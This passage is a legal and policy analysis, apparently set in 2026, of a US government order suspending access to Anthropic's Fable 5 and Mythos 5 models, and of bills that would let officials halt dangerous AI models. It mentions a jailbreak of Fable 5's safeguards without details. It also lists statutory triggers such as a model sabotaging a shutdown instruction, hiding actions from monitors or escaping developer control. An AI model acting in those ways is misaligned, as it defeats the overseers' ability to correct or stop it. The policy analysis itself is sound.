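Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The company later reviewed Amazon's findings, in which Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code demonstrating how to exploit one.

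Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its own Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and says that all of them could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government could easily check it, since it knew what Amazon had found and could use the same models.

The administration's best argument is that if researchers had jailbroken Fable 5 within days of its launch, a hostile intelligence service might get much further. Only safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and almost any human expert.

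Anthropic replies that it deliberately set the safeguards to block many harmless requests, and that the jailbreak unlocked only behaviour within this safety margin. Testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's experts disagreed with the main reason for its order, but the public has only Anthropic's account of their opinion.

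Officials may have had classified evidence. Some news reports said that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, which would be far more serious than the jailbreak. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that this claim rests on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised it. A judge could still test secret evidence, because American courts can examine classified documents in private. Four House members asked Lutnick for his evidence in a letter on 18 June and gave him the option of a classified briefing (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

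### Whether it kept the capability from anyone

While Fable 5 was offline, nobody could use the jailbreak, but this advanced the order's aim only if the jailbreak gave attackers help they could not get elsewhere. If Anthropic's tests are right, Chinese intelligence officers could have obtained the same help from Kimi K2.7, so withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive them of it. The order did more to guard against a hypothetical jailbreak that would have unlocked everything Mythos 5 can do.

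Hoefer distinguishes two standards the government could have applied. One is essentially the marginal-risk test that Kapoor and colleagues favour, and the reported jailbreak would not justify an order under it. The other is a capability standard, under which the government restricts any model with a dangerous ability, even if other available models have the same ability. This standard would justify an order, but it would also have applied to GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale and had matched an earlier Mythos model on AISI's simulated network attack.

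Hoefer thinks critics underrate the capability standard, because proof that a model offers something new may come too late to stop the capability from spreading. That worry is weaker for a hosted model like Fable 5, which Anthropic switched off within hours.

The government could also say that it started with the strongest model and planned to deal with others later. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models, but by 26 June it had asked OpenAI to limit a new release, which makes the policy look less selective. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was fighting Anthropic in a separate court case, publicly celebrated the order. An American court that found the order underinclusive would want to know whether it was partly meant to punish Anthropic.

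### The milder steps that were open

The House members asked Lutnick whether officials had invited Anthropic to pause, restrict or repair the model voluntarily, how much time they had allowed, and whether they had shared the facts behind their concern. The answers matter a good deal to whether the order was necessary.

| Milder step | Why it seems to have been possible | The government's best reply |
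|---|---|---|
| Give Anthropic time to repair the jailbreak | Anthropic had a new safeguard ready within 18 days | Sacks says that Anthropic refused to repair it |
| Block all security-related requests to Fable 5 | The model already had screening programs that Anthropic could make stricter | A jailbreak is a way past such programs |
| Exclude users in China, Russia and other listed countries | The regulation that Lutnick cited is about such countries | Spies can hide their location or work through front companies |
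| Issue the same order with a few days' notice | Anthropic could have looked for a way to check nationality | The danger was immediate |
| Let approved US organisations keep Mythos 5 | The department allowed this two weeks later | Officials needed time to vet them |

The lack of a notice period is the hardest omission to defend. Lutnick's order did not prohibit Americans from using either model, but they lost access because Anthropic had no way to separate them from everyone else within hours. Officials should have foreseen the full shutdown because Anthropic faced criminal penalties for letting in a single foreign user, though the government could still call it the company's own choice. In the following weeks, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship, according to a separate legal analysis on Mondaq.

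If Sacks's account is accurate, the administration tried a milder step and Anthropic turned it down. This would distinguish the case from *McCullen*, in which Massachusetts had barely used the laws it already had. But a company cannot repair a safeguard in 90 minutes, so if officials set no other deadline, they in effect asked for a shutdown. Records of Friday's calls would probably show which account is right.

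Urgency justified skipping milder steps only if waiting a few days was dangerous. The department could have shut Fable 5 down at any point during a repair period, for example if Anthropic missed a deadline or someone found a worse jailbreak. Attackers could have used the jailbreak in the meantime, but Anthropic was monitoring the model's use and could close accounts.

The reported Chinese access does little to justify a worldwide shutdown either. If the group had an account, Anthropic could have closed that account. If it had stolen the weights, it could run the model on its own computers even after a shutdown. A shutdown would make most sense if officials believed the group was using many accounts that Anthropic could not identify.

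In an American court, the outcome would depend on the level of review. The government would probably lose under strict scrutiny, because it would have to prove that each of these alternatives was less effective. Judges might defer to the government's security predictions, but in the TikTok case officials had spent a long time studying the alternative they rejected. If access to a model is not protected speech, the government would need to show only a reasonable link between the order and its aim, and it probably could.

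A European court using the lenient review in *Fedesa* might also accept the aim and the choice of measure. The order would still have difficulty meeting the Siracusa Principles, which require a clear and accessible law of general application, because Lutnick used an unpublished letter to one company.

### What the shutdown cost

Fable 5 was offline for about 18 days. Anthropic had described it as available to hundreds of millions of people, although far fewer may have used it in the three days before the order. Users still had access to Anthropic's other models, and for most of them the loss was probably an inconvenience.

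Some businesses lost more. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, had built its development work around Fable 5 and employed programmers in Canada. In a lawsuit filed on 23 June, it called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion was trying to persuade a judge to act quickly, so it described the harm in the strongest terms.

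The order probably did the most harm to security. Mythos 5's users, defenders looking for flaws in important software, lost the model for two weeks or longer. Axios reported that the loss also weakened the cyber capabilities of allied countries. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. The original order also shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have helped repair the safeguard.

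For a rough sense of the possible benefit, suppose that public access to Fable 5 added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe that would kill a million people. This is the gap between vetted access and an exclusive holder in the invented example used earlier. Over 18 days the added risk would be:

0.1 × 18 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.005 percentage points

That is about one chance in 20,000, or 50 expected deaths, and most people would accept 18 days without a new AI model to prevent them. The balance would favour the government if the added risk were real. But if other models gave attackers the same help, the added risk was close to zero, and the order may have done more harm than good because defenders lost time. So the order's weakest points are the proof of danger and the neglect of milder steps, not the size of the burden.

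### The request to OpenAI

On the day that Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, a model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had shown the government the model in advance and, at the government's request, was releasing it first to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer. Fortune reported that OpenAI told customers it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

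The executive order of 2 June had created only a voluntary review, so an excluded customer had no government decision to appeal. American courts can still hear challenges to informal government pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. It had no power to ban a book, but a distributor stopped selling the listed titles after police visited to ask what it had done about them. The Supreme Court treated this as unconstitutional censorship and let the publishers sue, although the commission had pressured the distributor rather than them.

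The Supreme Court updated the rule in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The gun-rights group alleged that New York's insurance regulator had offered to overlook an insurer's violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously held that officials may try to persuade companies but may not coerce them in order to punish or suppress views the government dislikes. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

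The government had power over OpenAI because it had just used export controls to stop models from Anthropic, a rival. No public evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI, and the company described the arrangement as cooperation. A court might still find that the order against Anthropic made an explicit threat unnecessary.

An excluded customer would also have to show that *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* apply. Those cases protect speech, and courts have not decided whether access to a language model counts. The officials also seem to have been worried about hacking, not about anyone's opinions. Standing would be another obstacle. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out a case about social media moderation because the users who sued had not shown that government pressure was likely to harm them in the future. OpenAI's customers would find it easier to show causation, because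 the company has said publicly that it limited access at the government's request.

The export controls on Mythos 5 ended on 30 June, but Anthropic restored access only for US organisations the government had approved, and said it was coordinating with officials to add others. The public record doesn't show which law, if any, would have stopped Anthropic from readmitting its foreign partners that day.

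### Litigation and new rules up to December 2026

No court appears to have ruled on the June order. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and Legion dropped its lawsuit after the department lifted the controls (Sawicki, 7 July 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). An August judgment concerned the Pentagon's separate blacklisting of Anthropic (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

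A short-lived order against a hosted model can easily escape judicial review. If the government lifts it before a judge decides, the challenger no longer needs a remedy, and the government can use the same legal theory again. Congress could settle the question of authority by passing a law. A bill introduced in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

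In November the Commerce Department extended export controls to the remote use of advanced chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will give customers linked to China or other listed countries remote access to computing power above a threshold of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also covers the use of those chips to train or supply models for such customers, but not an ordinary person's questions to Fable 5. It also removed the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations.

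The November rule comes much closer to meeting the necessity test than the June letter did. It names the countries, sets a threshold that applies to every supplier, allows 60 days for public comment, and gives companies that already provide such access 90 days to obtain a licence. But its legal basis is open to some of the same doubts. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported the remote access bill, apparently assuming that it needed new powers.

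## Writing the tests into laws on dangerous AI

The June order and the November rule rely on disputed readings of export law. In late 2026, members of Congress were considering several bills that would give the government clearer powers. The bills differ mostly in who decides that a model is too dangerous, what that official must show, and how soon a court can review the decision.

### Safeguards whether or not the Constitution requires them

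Courts may take years to decide whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that the question is open but argues that any licensing regime for weights should include First Amendment protections.

One reason to agree is that the protections could keep the licensing law from being struck down. If Congress leaves them out and the Supreme Court later treats weights as speech, judges could strike down the law just as a developer was about to release something dangerous. A law with the protections has a good chance of surviving whichever way the Court rules, though they would add some delay and paperwork.

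Mark and Scher suggest the four safeguards described earlier: clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review and a burden of proof on the government. They add two points from outside speech law. Congress has to grant the power itself, because under the major questions doctrine courts doubt that an agency can settle matters of great economic or political importance under a vague statute. The law should also say when a developer becomes legally entitled to release a model, because the government must normally offer some notice and hearing before it takes an entitlement away. If the entitlement begins with approval, the government takes it away when it withdraws a model already on sale, but not when it refuses to approve a new one.

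The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supervised this work, presents *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* as a starting point and not the final word.

These safeguards mainly govern procedure. An agency could publish its standards, decide within a week and defend its refusal in court without ever asking whether a repair or vetted access would have been enough. If Congress wants officials to apply the necessity test, it should write the test into the statute, as Montana did for state limits on private computing.

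A record of the alternatives would be useful even under a lenient standard of review. Valeska (2026), in *Intermediate Scrutiny as Proportionality Review in First Amendment Doctrine*, finds that federal courts applying intermediate scrutiny now often demand evidence and ask whether a milder measure would work about as well. The Supreme Court did not require the least restrictive means in the TikTok case, so a government might win without such a record, but that would be risky.

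### The proposals before Congress

Anthropic, whose models the June order shut down, has drafted its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it created a foreseeable, near-term danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

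The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), U.S. House bill H.R. 9917, would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but only after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from monitors, or doing something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's casualty and damage thresholds match those in Anthropic's draft. The Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination, and a final order after a written finding.

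Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judges unsafe. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the extent of this power was still under discussion. The negotiators had not published the bill's text.

| | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
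|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties | An incident that has already occurred | Present or impending risk of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties | A model judged unsafe |
| Who decides | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | The government; details unsettled |
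| What officials must show | The risk above; the standard of proof is not public | That the incident occurred | A preliminary basis at first, then a written finding | Not public |
| Milder measures | Not public | The action must be "proportionate" to the incident | A chance to repair the model first, unless the danger is too urgent | Not public |
| When a court can look | Before the model is halted | As soon as the order issues, if the company petitions within 60 days | Only after a final order | When the company challenges the decision |
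| Expiry | Not public | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | Not public |

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that H.R. 9917 was still in the Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu, its Democratic sponsor, wanted a vote before the Congress ended in January. H.R. 9925 went to two House committees in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, has been rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without its Republican author, Jay Obernolte.

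The November elections gave Democrats majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so a bill would need President Trump's agreement or many Republican votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Any bill that hasn't passed by January will have to start again in the new Congress.

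### How soon a judge would see the case

The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order can last 45 days, and no court may review or suspend it before the Secretary issues a final order, though courts could still hear a claim that the Act itself was unconstitutional. An order like the one in June could therefore begin and end without a judge examining the reasons for it, and a suit like Legion's would probably have failed for lack of jurisdiction.

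The developer would instead get a hearing inside the Commerce Department. It would have ten days to request one, and the department 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. That is much more than Anthropic received in June, when officials offered only verbal evidence, but the Secretary would be reviewing the Secretary's own order.

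Once the order became final, a federal court in Washington could set it aside if it was "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under this ordinary test for agency decisions, judges ask whether officials considered the relevant facts and gave sensible reasons, but not whether they chose the least restrictive means.

Anthropic's draft puts the judge first. Whether that is safe depends on how the developer releases the model. Suppose a hosted model really does add 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, and a judge takes three days to decide. The delay then adds:

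2 × 3 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.016 percentage points

That is about one chance in 6,000, which seems a tolerable risk to accept for an independent decision. But if the developer publishes the weights on the second day, the judge's ruling comes too late, and the added risk continues for as long as the model is useful to attackers. A sensible law would let officials stop the publication of weights for a few days while a judge considered the evidence.

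The AI Kill Switch Act allows a company to go to court immediately, but it gives the court no standard to apply. The company also has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the order stands.

### What the bills require on milder measures

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a necessity test. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger is too urgent to wait. The order may cover only some users, purposes or channels of access, so the Secretary could restrict one hacking function and leave the rest of the model available. The order must also describe any fix that would remove the danger.

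However, the availability of a repair "shall not be a precondition" to an order, so the Secretary could suspend a whole model even if the same document describes the fix that would make it safe. Necessity matters more once the order is in force, because the Secretary must lift any part of it that is no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophe. A developer can apply for this and must get an answer within 14 days.

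The AI Kill Switch Act requires action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This test compares the action with the incident, not with alternative actions. If a model caused a serious incident through one customer's account, shutting down the whole model might be proportionate to the damage even though closing the account would have ended the incident. Under another provision, the Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to take graduated steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or switching to an earlier version. Congress could fix most of the problem by requiring the Secretary to use the mildest of those steps that would work.

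### What the bills miss

Requiring a risk to be "imminent" before officials can act works poorly for open-weight models. A developer may be about to publish a model that would help someone build a weapon two years later, and the last chance to prevent that harm is in the days before release. A lawyer could argue that the risk is "impending", which is enough under the FRONTIER Act, but the law should say directly that officials may act when a release would be irreversible.

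The AI Kill Switch Act is even less suited to this problem, because it applies only after an incident. It also covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "the technology" means a particular model, a model released in June would not be covered until the following January at the earliest. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but Broadband Breakfast questions whether it would cover that attack, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

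The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the department may raise that threshold but not lower it. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the slowest rate Barnett cites, a capability that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would need about 7 × 10²⁵ next year. New developers could then build a model with the same dangerous capability without coming under the law.

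The FRONTIER Act partly adopts the idea of marginal risk. It does not count information that people can already find in a similar form outside foundation models. A government could therefore treat Fable 5's answers as dangerous even though a Chinese model gave the same ones. This would make orders easier to justify but weaken the claim that they protect anyone.

A larger gap is that the definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If Congress created an exclusive government holder of a capability and authorised its work, the emergency power might not reach that work, however dangerous it was. The Act also gives excluded users no role in the department's hearing and no way to apply to have an order lifted. A hospital that lost its security tools would have to rely on the developer or try to challenge the final order in court.

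Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would stop other federal agencies from using their own powers to suspend models. This is meant to prevent another improvised order like the one in June. *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (The Eternally Radical Idea, 2026) criticised that order because the public was not told what the threat was or what legal authority the government was using. But the FRONTIER Act's rule applies only to actions based on an imminent catastrophic risk. The June letter cited the danger that foreign military-intelligence users would obtain the models, so a future Commerce Secretary could write a similar letter and argue that the rule did not apply. The Act would close this loophole if it covered every order that restricts a model because of what the model can do.

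### Clauses for a narrow exclusive mandate

The bills let the government stop a model, but none of the published texts gives one holder the sole right to run it. If Congress wanted to grant that right for a few capabilities, the tests and evidence above suggest clauses like these, with illustrative figures.

| Subject | Clause in plain words |
|---|---|
| Listed capabilities | The exclusive right covers two capabilities: giving someone without specialist training decisive help in making a pandemic pathogen, and disabling several well-defended essential services without human direction. Everyone may use models that lack them. Only Congress may add to the list. |
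| Accepted risk | The agency publishes the yearly risk that it will accept before it sees the results of any comparison between measures. |
| Evidence on file | The agency files tests from the past six months. They compare people using the model with people using everything already public, including open-weight models. |
| Alternatives tried | The agency tests safeguards and vetted access, or shows why a test would be too dangerous or come too late. If either keeps the risk within the published limit, the agency must choose it. |
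| Judge's approval | The exclusion begins only when a federal judge approves it. While the judge decides, the agency may block the capability or the publication of weights for up to seven days. |
| Secret evidence | The judge sees all of it. Excluded people receive an unclassified summary, and a lawyer with security clearance argues their case. |
| Outside users | Anyone with a defensive or scientific need may apply for supervised use. The holder answers within 14 days and gives reasons, and an independent panel hears appeals. |
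| Control of the holder | An independent inspector reads the holder's logs and can stop a use. The risk of theft and misuse by the holder counts towards the published limit. |
| Renewal | The exclusive right ends after six months unless the judge renews it on new evidence. It ends sooner if a comparable model becomes public. |

Politicians would probably resist the clause on accepted risk, because ministers would not want to announce what chance of a pandemic they consider tolerable. The FRONTIER Act refers only to a "foreseeable and material" risk. It does require the largest developers' safety measures to ensure that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but this tests balance without testing necessity. A model with benefits worth 100 and an expected harm of 40 would pass, even if a cheap safeguard could cut the harm to 5.

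The mandate needs renewal every six months because exclusivity wears off quickly. Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind in hacking range from about four to seven months, so a longer mandate would often outlast its purpose. A biological capability might stay exclusive for longer, in which case renewal should be easy to justify.

Six months is too short for a laboratory trial like the one on novices, which took more than a year to organise and run. The government should be able to start with evidence that is quicker to gather, since AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release. The judge should then expect better evidence at each renewal.

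The earlier formula, under which a state should act once the probability of danger exceeds C ÷ (C + L), gives a rough idea of how much more proof longer restrictions should require. Suppose an irreversible release would do 100 units of harm if the danger is real, and each week of needless restriction does one unit. A one-week freeze is then worthwhile if the probability of danger exceeds 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. The threshold is about 21% (26 ÷ 126) for a six-month mandate and about 51% (104 ÷ 204) for a two-year one. Officials could get a short freeze on little more than a well-founded suspicion, but to keep a capability exclusive for two years they would need to show that the danger was more likely than not.

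The clause on outside users makes the holder more like a custodian than a monopolist. Defenders of strict exclusivity may object that every outside user adds another way for the capability to leak. The holder could answer most requests by running the model itself and handing over only the results, such as a list of flaws in a hospital's own network. If even this arrangement exceeded the published limit, the judge could approve a version without outside users, but the agency would have to prove with its own tests that the limit would be exceeded.

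### Whether judges are fast and expert enough

Judges can move quickly when a statute or an emergency requires it. Ordinary lawsuits take years, which critics may say is too slow for a technology that changes every few months. But in the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court ruled 15 days after the first order against the *New York Times*. The FRONTIER Act would require the trial court to set a schedule within ten days of a challenge.

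Agencies can be slow too, and Mark and Scher worry that ordinary rule-making may not keep up with AI. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to issue its main regulations. AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the tasks will be about 2.4 times as long by the deadline. Asking a judge to approve an order adds days, which is a short delay compared with the months it takes to write the rules.

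The objection that judges lack expertise is more serious. Few judges can tell whether a virology test measures anything useful, and a confident official may persuade them too easily. But judges can check much of what the clauses require without scientific training. They can see whether the agency tested vetted access, whether it gave the testers the same time and budget in each comparison, whether the estimates overlap, and whether the agency chose its risk limit before it saw the results. Courts already do this kind of work in speech cases, if Valeska is right. For the harder questions, a judge can appoint an independent expert.

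As with proof of the danger, a judge should defer to officials mainly on questions that nobody can test, such as how many people might attempt an attack. Whether safeguards would fail can be tested, yet the *Fedesa* judges gave officials the benefit of the doubt on that kind of claim when they upheld the hormone ban.

When a judge in a secret hearing hears only the government's side, nobody points out that a public model gives the same help or that an intelligence report has a single source. The lawyer with security clearance is there to raise such points. The clause would achieve little if the agency could choose this lawyer or limit which documents the lawyer sees, so the court should make the appointment.

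*The Once and Future Fable 5* (2026), a post on LessWrong, doubts that judges will have the final say on AI, and predicts that rulings that seem crazy or unacceptable enough will be overridden or ignored. That is a real possibility if a ruling leaves a government with no lawful way to stop something it sincerely believes is about to kill thousands of people. The seven-day freeze and the private review of secret evidence make it less likely, because officials could act at once and still obey the court. These clauses would not restrain an official determined to ignore any ruling, but neither would a statute without them.
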